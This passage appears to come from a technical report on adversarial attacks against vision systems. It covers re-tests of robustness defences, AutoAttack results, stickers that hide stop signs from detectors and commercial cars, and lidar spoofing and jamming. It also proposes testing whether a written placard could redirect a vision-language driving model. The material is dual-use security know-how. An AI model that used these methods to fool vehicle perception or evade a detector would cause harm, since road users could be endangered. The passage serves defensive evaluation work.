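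The k-winners defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A minute change to the image can change which values survive, so the loss has sudden jumps and its gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 50.0 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

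Another defence combined the votes of several networks using an error-correcting code. A logarithm in the software made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the logarithm and trying every wrong class as the attack's target reduced accuracy from 57 per cent to under 5 per cent.

Better use of standard attacks was enough to defeat a third defence, a group of networks trained to give different wrong answers from one another. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01. Each row of the table adds to the changes made to the attack in the rows above.

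| Change to the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' test, with 10 steps of PGD | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Second kind of attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

Running the search for more than 250 steps made no further difference, but this showed convergence for only one kind of attack, a limit that a careful tester could have missed. A second kind starts from a heavily altered image that the networks already misclassify and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It can succeed where a search that starts near the original gets stuck.

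Attackers can defeat detectors as well as classifiers. One defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores changed too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are less stable than ordinary images. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. All the altered images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none. An input monitor that reliably recognises fog may be just as easy to defeat on purpose, because its developers tuned it to changes that were not designed to evade it.

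Accuracy did not fall to near zero in every re-test. For a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it, accuracy fell from about 57 to 43.9 per cent. The same adversarially trained network scored 42.5 per cent without the blending, so almost all of the remaining accuracy came from the training.

### AutoAttack and the re-measured models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate attacks of this kind. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that automation could still catch many exaggerated claims. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

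- a version of PGD that chooses its own step size;
- the same method with a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The first two attacks start with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve it and continue from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled. This avoids the badly chosen step size that had made the group of networks above look more robust than they were.

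The second loss deals with overconfident networks. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decision, but it lowers the probability of the second class to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. Croce and Hein instead divide the lead of the correct class by the gap between the first and third scores, which gives (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

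For 48 of 49 published models without random components, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The next table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with CIFAR-10 models by Wang and Zhang; Zhang and Xu; Pang and colleagues; and Xiao and colleagues, who developed the k-winners defence.

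| Model | Clean | Claimed | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

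Wang and Zhang's model was far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' older model according to the developers' figures, but far less robust when tested with AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues' model appeared to resist PGD almost perfectly when the attack used the usual loss, but it failed on every image when the attack used the new loss. The most effective single attack on Xiao and colleagues' model was the one that uses no gradients.

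Under AutoAttack, a network with the k-winners defence kept an accuracy of 18.5 per cent, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence reduced another such network's accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

An attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, and without a proven lower limit nobody knows how far the true figure is below it. One network for handwritten digits had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96 per cent, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. The developers' own attack had reduced it only to 96.38 per cent.

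### RobustBench and the cost of robust accuracy

*RobustBench* describes a public leaderboard that is based on AutoAttack and covered more than 120 models at the time of the paper. The organisers welcome attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness, and the RobustBench software documentation also invites anyone with a better attack to submit it. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each model's best known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack figure. This partly addresses Tramèr and colleagues' concern, but only for models that someone has tested with further attacks.

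*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 from about 71 per cent to 73.71 per cent. Their model was 93.68 per cent accurate on clean images, while the best ordinary classifiers are close to 100 per cent. The ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scored 63.4 per cent on clean images and 27.6 per cent under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. The leaderboard takes new entries, so these results may not be the records for 2026.

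The gain on CIFAR-10 required a lot of computation and data. Running a 10-step attack on every training image makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues also used 300 million synthetic images from generative models, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Training their classifier, which sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a few per cent of their estimate for the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama.

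To find out whether more computing would solve the problem, they trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest version, for perfect synthetic images, is

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The formulas showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images at the same cost, scored about one point higher.

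The formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Reaching human performance, estimated at about the same level, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This figure extrapolates to almost a billion times the computation of the largest training run and assumes the same family of networks and training method. It is good evidence that enlarging these networks will not be enough, but weak evidence about what a different method could achieve.

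Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.46 per cent. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 per cent.

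Only three researchers judged the images, and they may have been biased because the experiment was their own. The network still misclassified 1,902 valid images, or 19 per cent of the test set, so invalid images explain only a minority of its errors.

### A checklist for a credible test

A developer can avoid most of the errors in these cases with six checks:

1. State the perturbation set, and assume that the attacker knows the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker should know their distribution but not the values drawn in a particular run.
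2. Attack the complete system, including any image processing and detector. Use a smooth approximation for steps that have no useful gradient, and average the gradient over random ones.
3. Use several kinds of attack, at least one of them without gradients, and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. If two attacks each fool 40 per cent of the images, and no image is fooled by both, accuracy under attack is at most 20 per cent.
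4. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and try several step sizes.
5. Enlarge the permitted change until accuracy reaches zero.
6. Look for results in the wrong order, such as a one-step attack that beats PGD, an attack without access to the network that beats one with access, or random sampling that finds errors where a gradient search finds none.

The fifth check works because no classifier can be robust to unlimited changes. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10 per cent of the time. The developers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy at this limit, which proves that their attack was missing failures, but they took the decline in accuracy as evidence of robustness.

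Limiting the attacker's computing time is a poor substitute for these checks. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence that makes the search for an adversarial input take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust.

### Do small pixel-wise limits matter?

Critics can object that these tests do not represent a real threat. An attacker would need control of the camera, the data link or the software to change each pixel of a car's camera image by up to 8/255, and could then replace the whole image. Someone outside the car has to alter the scene, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, which may change a few hundred pixels by a large amount. The change also does not need to be invisible if nobody is checking the images. On this view, researchers have spent years studying a set of perturbations chosen mainly because it is easy to define.

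The limit is also an imperfect measure of what people see, as the invalid images show. Tramèr and colleagues found a starker example in a defence for handwritten digits. Its claimed accuracy was over 75 per cent when an attacker could change any 55 pixels, but changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. A classifier that keeps its original answer after such a change may be wrong.

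Supporters of adversarial tests reply that the tests reveal what a network relies on. Mądry and colleagues argue that, security aside, failures under imperceptible changes show that models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". If a network changes its answer from "horse" to "truck" when the altered image still looks like a horse, it must be using features that have little to do with a horse's shape. A new camera or different image compression might also remove those features, without any attacker.

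Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support. After heavy adversarial training, some of the changes that fooled the network also made people see the same wrong object, which suggests that the network had come to rely more on features that people use. But the images were tiny and the panel was small. Robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on changes capped at each pixel gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, and Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network did worse in severe fog than the ordinary one.

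The objection is right about the threat, since a robust accuracy of 74 per cent does not mean that 26 per cent of attacks on a real car would succeed. The test is more useful as a diagnostic, because a failure shows that the network depends on something other than the object, and the altered image gives engineers a specific case to investigate.

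## Altered road signs and false lidar returns

An attacker with no access to a car's software can still change what its sensors measure, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign or shining a laser at a lidar. This attacker has much less control over the input than attackers in the image-classifier tests. A camera in a moving car records a sign at a different size and angle in every frame, the light changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. In 2017, researchers disagreed about how much protection this variation gives.

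### One set of stickers for many viewpoints

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a single change to a stop sign that would fool a classifier from many viewpoints. They photographed a sign at various distances and angles and in different light, and made further versions by cropping the photographs and changing their brightness. A gradient search then looked for the change δ with the lowest value of

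size of δ + printing error + average over all photographs of L( f(photograph with δ), "speed limit 45" )

where f is the classifier and L is its loss for the chosen wrong label. A change that works in only one photograph hardly lowers the average, so the search favours changes that work in most of them. The researchers also confined some of the changes to patches that people might take for graffiti.

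The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. One sorted images into 17 kinds of US road sign and was 91 per cent accurate on ordinary test images. The other was trained on German signs plus the US stop sign and was 95.7 per cent accurate. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. They then fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. The table shows how often the classifier gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

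| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a slightly altered sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The 67 per cent success rate understates the danger of the graffiti stickers. All five images in which the stickers failed were taken from 10 feet or less, and every image taken from 15 feet or more was misclassified. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers 10 feet in a third of a second, so recognising the sign at that distance would be too late.

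A more serious weakness is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand, whereas a car's software must find the sign itself. When they cropped less exactly, the black and white stickers still produced the intended label in 70 per cent of images with one classifier and 60 per cent with the other, but the sign had still been located in advance.

### The dispute over object detectors

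Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a change in distance would stop altered signs from fooling a detector. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool the object detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, their most effective method reduced the detection rate from 65 to 29 per cent. From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the unaltered ones. When they attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, YOLO rarely made a mistake, although it once labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames. They suggested that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames.

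The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs too. The researchers also computed each change for a single photograph, without looking for one that works at several distances. One of their attacks worked better at the greater distance. Signs altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool a classifier were detected at 70 per cent of the normal rate at half a metre, but at only 23 per cent of it at 1.5 metres.

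*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing a sign removes most of the variation in distance and angle that was supposed to make the test hard. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and rarely draws it exactly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels the sign. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

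This was a fair correction to any claim about cars. But the stickers had been designed to fool other networks, so their failure showed only that they did not transfer to these detectors. Stickers designed against the detectors themselves might still fool them.

Eykholt's group soon ran such a search. YOLO v2 considers 1,805 possible boxes in each image, and the new search reduced the highest stop-sign probability among them. It also varied the sign's position, size and perspective. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes a video in which YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. The full results appeared in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018):

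| Change and detector | Frames without a detected sign, laboratory | Frames without a detected sign, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The poster fooled Faster R-CNN, although the search for its pattern had used only YOLO. Lu's group also changed its position. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), by three of the group's four members, describes attacks that fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, though the attacks needed large changes.

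The exchange established that stickers can fool a detector, but the experiments covered distances of only about 30 feet and left tests with moving vehicles for later work. Whether a car stops also depends on how its system combines detections across frames. With the stickers outdoors, YOLO still detected the sign in more than a third of frames. A system that took a majority vote over all the frames would miss the sign, but one that acted on any single detection would not.

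### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks work on cars sold to the public. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, which they agreed not to name. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits; one does both. The researchers reproduced three methods for hiding signs, including Eykholt and colleagues'. Because car makers keep their software secret, the researchers computed the changes to the signs against two public detectors, hoping that they would also work on the cars. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector.

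The researchers drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, in sunshine on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as a success if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. In 28 combinations, all three attempts failed. The attacks in the other two hid the stop sign from the same car every time, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. No method hid the speed limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models.

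This is good evidence that success against a research model does not predict success against a particular car, but weaker evidence that the cars are safe from these attacks. Three failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The low speed also gave the cars far more chances to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than four seconds at 30.

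Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Why remembering a sign matters

In the same tests, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars store a sign's location. They placed a sign in view of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the empty spot. The three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for only about three seconds.

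A memory of this kind makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability p on each. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, but one success is enough to create a false sign:

probability of hiding the sign = pⁿ

probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it all ten times in only 35 per cent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign 10 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in 65 per cent of approaches. The real difference is probably smaller, because stickers that work in one frame are likely to work in the next. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected, the success rates of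 some published hiding attacks fell from between 50 and 90 per cent to at most 6.6 per cent, even for an attacker with full access to the model.

Memory alone cannot explain the failures on commercial cars, so differences between the cars' detectors or training data must matter too. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had memory.

Tsai and colleagues tested an attack on a small car that compares camera and lidar data but has no such memory. After the car had detected a stop sign, they used a patch to suppress the detection. With no defence active, the attack succeeded in 50 per cent of trials when it lasted half a second, 90 per cent at one second and 100 per cent at three seconds. Remembering the sign's position would have covered gaps of this length, but it would also have kept a false sign in place until the car had passed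 it.

### Altered signs in low sun and fog

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology combined altered signs with bad weather in CARLA, a driving simulator. Five detectors examined the camera images as a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. By the researchers' formula, a comfortable stop on a dry road takes 25.55 metres. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 by the time the car was that far from the sign, and not to fall below 0.75 afterwards.

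| Condition | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Lasting high confidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sign, clear weather | Above 0.75 | Before 25.55 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, low sun ahead | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Normal sign partly behind a parked ambulance, clear weather | About 0 | 13.55 m |

Adding fog and low light to the altered sign reduced confidence at the stopping distance from 0.40 to 0.02. The published examples do not include a normal sign in the same fog, so this drop does not establish a harmful interaction. If fog alone reduced confidence to 0.02, the alteration would have made no difference at that distance. If fog alone left it at 0.70, the combination would be much worse than either change alone. Vassilev and colleagues' other runs show that fog also makes normal signs harder to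 detect, so confidence with fog alone was probably between these two values.

The low sun made no difference at the stopping distance. The researchers describe this run as severe glare, but they set the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which they use to represent night elsewhere in their study. The run is therefore poor evidence about the glare in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

As the car approached in clear weather, confidence in the altered sign was about 0.65 between 44 and 35 metres, then fell to 0.15 at 32 metres. A car with a memory and a detection threshold of, say, 0.5 would have stored the sign before the drop. In the fog, confidence was already about 0.02 at 44 metres, so the car would have had no detection to store. Fog could therefore help an attacker by preventing the early detections that a memory depends on, though nobody seems to have tested this on a commercial car.

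The five detectors also largely agreed when confidence in the altered sign fell to 0.15, so an alarm based on disagreement would not have sounded. All five had learned from the same image collection, which makes a common cause of failure more likely. On a real road, without any attack, all five missed a stop sign partly hidden behind a pedestrian when a test car travelling at 25 miles per hour was at the stopping distance of 19 metres. The parked ambulance also impaired detection at the stopping distance more than the altered sign did in clear weather, so a developer who protects a car only against deliberate changes would overlook an everyday obstruction.

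Written messages may pose a different risk to vision-language driving models, such as the one Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested in fog. If the model can read text in the scene, a placard with a plausible instruction might change the planned path without any computed pattern. The text would only need to be legible, so changes in distance and angle would protect less than they do against stickers. Results from sign detectors do not apply to this risk, because a detector only chooses from a fixed list of objects. A useful test would compare the planned paths for the same scene with the message, with unrelated text and with a blank placard.

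### False and missing points in lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its echo. Light travels 0.3 metres per nanosecond and has to go out and back, so

distance = 0.15 metres × delay in nanoseconds

When a lidar pulse's echo returns after 200 nanoseconds, the sensor places the object 30 metres away. If laser light from another source arrives at the right moment, the sensor may record a point where nothing exists.

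False points produce a false car only if a neural network recognises an object in them. Cao and colleagues (2019) found that this made the attack difficult, so they used a method called Adv-LiDAR to search for points that the network would recognise as an object. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that they created a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo software. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives a success rate of 75 per cent. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a follow-up study using an older lidar, describes an attack that reliably produced up to 200 false points and no longer required the attacker to know the network's details. The evidence that such points can cause dangerous driving came from Apollo's simulator.

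One way to detect such an object is to check whether its lidar points are physically plausible. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 2 degrees apart vertically. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high intercepts about 800 beams at a distance of 5 metres and 200 at 10 metres. A "car" 5 metres away with only 200 points should be partly hidden behind something closer. If nothing is closer, and other beams pass through the supposed car and hit the road behind it, the object is probably false.

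Counting points becomes less useful as attacks improve. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes later work that produced thousands of false points in the shape of a chosen object while both the attacker and the target vehicle were moving. It also covers Sato and colleagues' (2024) tests of newer sensors, many of which vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable pattern (a fingerprint). These features made it much harder to inject a chosen shape. Random timing helps because an error of one microsecond in predicting a pulse shifts the false point by 150 metres.

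Sato and colleagues found an attack that removes objects from the view of newer lidars. It does not need to match the sensor's timing, because it only has to destroy real measurements and not place false ones at a particular position. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that a jammed sensor's output is close to random noise, and that nothing in an individual point shows whether it is real. According to the paper, cars using earlier defences still failed to detect pedestrians. It proposes recovering the scene from the full waveform, the complete record of returning light from which the sensor normally extracts a few distances. The waveform may preserve real echoes that are missing from the list of points.

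False points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots and some cars locate themselves by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shifted the resulting position estimate even in cities and indoors, where walls and other features normally make matching reliable. They detected the attack by comparing the lidar position with inertial dead reckoning, which adds up the vehicle's measured accelerations and turns.

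A laser cannot alter an inertial sensor's readings in this way, but those readings drift. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The comparison should therefore catch a sudden jump easily, but an attacker who shifts the position slowly might stay within the tolerance.

### Telling an attack from a fault

When a lidar fails to detect an object, the model receives the same gap in the data whether rain absorbed the pulse, dirt covered the sensor, a laser failed, or an attacker masked the echo. A clear road to the horizon also produces few points. A model that has learned to treat missing points as free space may therefore plan a path through a pedestrian.

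The surrounding data contain more evidence than the gap itself:

| Evidence | Typical of a fault or bad weather | Typical of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the gap | Dirt or a dead laser affects the same part of the sensor's view as the car turns | The affected direction follows a place beside the road or another vehicle |
| Echoes from the road surface | Fog weakens them in every direction, most of all at long range | They vanish or scatter in one sector, in clear air |
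| Timing | Messages stop, or a counter no longer increases | Pulses arrive that the sensor did not send, or that lack its fingerprint |
| Other sensors | In fog, the camera image loses contrast too | The camera and radar work normally and still detect an object in the gap |

None of these signs proves an attack. If a camera still detects a pedestrian in the gap, the lidar is wrong, but a broken laser would cause the same disagreement. Stray pulses can also come from another car's lidar. The evidence is stronger when several signs occur together, for example when foreign pulses and a gap both follow the same parked van.

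Changes to the sensor can make this evidence clearer. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* lists several that Shin and colleagues proposed in 2017: sensors with overlapping views, a narrower receiving angle, and pulses with random directions or shapes. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that none was a complete solution. Overlapping lidars help only if the attacker cannot reach them all, and a narrower angle still admits light from the direction the sensor faces.

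A car can react to corrupted sensor data without identifying the cause. Tsai and colleagues' system applies the same correction to the camera's distance estimate whether a fault or an attack has corrupted it, and slowing down is sensible in both cases. The cause matters more when deciding when to rely on the sensor again. If mud has splashed it, the car can use it once the data look normal, but an attacker can wait until then and resume the attack.

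An attacker may also want the car to stop. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* mentions an attack that keeps a car from moving off at a traffic light. A cautious system that accepts false obstacles, or stops whenever it suspects a fault, gives such an attacker more ways to block the road.

### Success rates and attack rates

The number of harmful attacks in a year depends on three quantities:

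harmful attacks = attempts × probability of success per attempt × probability of harm per success

The experiments on signs and lidar show that attacks are feasible, sometimes with only printed stickers. They provide evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, but not about how often people will attempt one. Counting past attempts would not give a stable rate, because people may start or stop trying for reasons unrelated to the technology, and a published success may lead others to copy it.

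The measured success rates also depend on the attacker's choices. Wang and colleagues' 6.7 per cent is an average over the combinations they chose to test, so it roughly describes an attacker who picks a car and a method at random. An attacker who owned the vulnerable car could try all six altered stop signs (three methods, each computed against two detectors), find the two that worked every time and use only those, which would bring the success rate closer to 100 per cent.

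One successful attack can also affect many vehicles. If 2,000 cars pass an altered sign each day and 2 per cent of them are a vulnerable model, the sign causes up to 40 failures a day at the same junction. Random camera faults at the same average rate would be scattered over many roads.

The probability of harm is just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues recorded a symbol on a dashboard, and a driver who sees the road sign can stop without the symbol. A driverless car has no driver to do this, but it may have a stored map that includes the sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that these maps can be out of date, especially for temporary signs at roadworks or near school buses.

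An attacker could also cover or remove the sign, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and deceives people too, so computed stickers seem an unlikely choice. Their advantage for the attacker is that drivers can still read the sign, so nobody has an obvious reason to report it and it may stay in place for weeks. A manufacturer can shorten that time, without knowing how likely the attack is, by having its cars report every mapped stop sign that their cameras did not detect.

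## Adversarial examples as a test for overfitting

A classifier's measured accuracy may be too high because of overfitting, which means that the model performs better on the data used to build or select it than on new data from the same distribution. Researchers usually take this accuracy for granted when they report that an attack reduces it, for example from 95 to 10 per cent. Adversarial examples can help to detect overfitting, but only if the tester corrects for having searched for errors.

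### Four kinds of overfitting

| Problem | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the training set | The model learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new data | Accuracy is higher on training data than on a separate test set |
| Overfitting to the test set | Developers try many models on one test set and keep the best | Accuracy is higher on the test set than on new data |
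| Contamination | Test items, or near copies of them, are in the training data | Accuracy is higher on the leaked items than on new ones |
| Robust overfitting | Adversarial training continues for too long | Accuracy under attack rises on training images but falls on test images |

A high score on a separate test set is good evidence that a model has not merely memorised its training data, but it cannot rule out test-set reuse or contamination, because both raise the score.

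Suppose a developer compares 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on 1,000 test images. Chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point. If the models make independent errors, the highest score will be about 93 per cent, although the model that achieves it is no better than the rest. With 10,000 test images, the highest score will be about 91 per cent. Keeping the images secret does not prevent this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that the model and the test set stop being independent as soon as the scores influence which model the developer chooses.

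Contamination has a similar effect. A language model that answers 80 per cent of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test will score 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82 per cent.

### Moving test images onto nearby errors

The direct check is to collect new test data, but these may differ from the old data in other ways. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, proposed a check that needs only the original test set. An overfitted model makes unusually few errors on the exact test images, but it should still make errors on similar images nearby. The method has four steps:

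1. For each test image that the model classifies correctly, search for a small change that causes an error. If the search succeeds, replace the image with the changed version. Leave all other images alone, including those the model already gets wrong.
2. Give each misclassified image a weight, equal to its probability in the original data divided by its probability after the replacements.
3. Add up these weights and divide by the number of test images. This gives the weighted error.
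4. Subtract the ordinary test error. If the gap is larger than chance can explain, the model and the test set are probably not independent.

Without the weights, the search would make any model look overfitted. For example, if there are only eight possible images, A to H, each equally likely, a model that misclassifies A and B has a true error rate of 25 per cent. The search moves C and D onto A, moves E onto B and finds no error near F, G or H.

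| Original image | After the search | Weight | Ordinary error | Weighted error minus ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/3 | 1 | −2/3 |
| B | B | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| C | A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| D | A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| E | B | 1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| F, G, H | Unchanged | – | 0 | 0 |

The model now misclassifies five of the eight images, or 62.5 per cent. But three of the images are now at A, which makes A three times as likely as before, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The two at B each get a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2, and dividing by the eight images gives the true error rate of 25 per cent.

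The same cancellation works in general. If P(x) is the original probability of an image and P′(x) its probability after the search, then

expected weighted error = sum over misclassified x of P′(x) × P(x)/P′(x) = sum over misclassified x of P(x) = true error rate

The division is always possible because misclassified images stay unchanged, so P′(x) is at least as large as P(x). Statisticians call this correction importance weighting. It makes the weighted error unbiased, meaning correct on average over test sets drawn independently of the model.

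Suppose a developer has chosen the model because it does well on a test set that contains only C to H. The ordinary error is zero, but the weighted error is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2)/6, or 19 per cent. In the table, the negative differences come from misclassified images and the positive ones from their neighbours. Overfitting removes the misclassified images from the test set but leaves their neighbours, so the differences no longer cancel. Six images are too few to prove overfitting, because a random sample of six would contain neither A nor B 18 per cent of the time. In a sample of thousands, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance.

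### Conditions on the search and the data

The method assumes that every image has one correct label and that the search never changes it. The tester must also calculate the weights, which is difficult because nobody knows how probable a given photograph is. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore restricted the search to changes that should leave an image's probability the same. They shifted photographs by up to five pixels horizontally, vertically or both, which gives 120 shifts. ImageNet classifiers normally receive the central part of a larger picture, so the researchers could move the window without inventing pixels at the edges.

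When several shifts caused an error, the search chose the one with the most confident wrong answer. The weight of a misclassified image x is then

weight = 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of neighbouring images that the search would move to x. The program counts them by running the search from every possible neighbour, whether or not that neighbour is in the test set. Equal probabilities for the original and shifted images therefore do not make all the weights equal to 1, as the example with eight images shows.

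One can reasonably assume that shifting an ordinary photograph by five pixels does not change how likely it is. The assumption fails for collections of carefully centred objects, so the researchers exclude CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits. If the assumption fails unnoticed, a gap can appear without any overfitting.

The changes must also be the right size. In a test with artificial data, the researchers trained a linear classifier on half of its own test points and penalised it for using the only informative input. Its true error rate was about 50 per cent, but its test error must have been about 25 per cent because it correctly classified the half it had trained on. The method reliably detected this overfitting when it moved points by a distance of 10 to 50. Much smaller moves produce too few new errors, while very large ones put points where real data hardly ever occur, so those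 points have weights close to zero.

### The ImageNet result and its limited power

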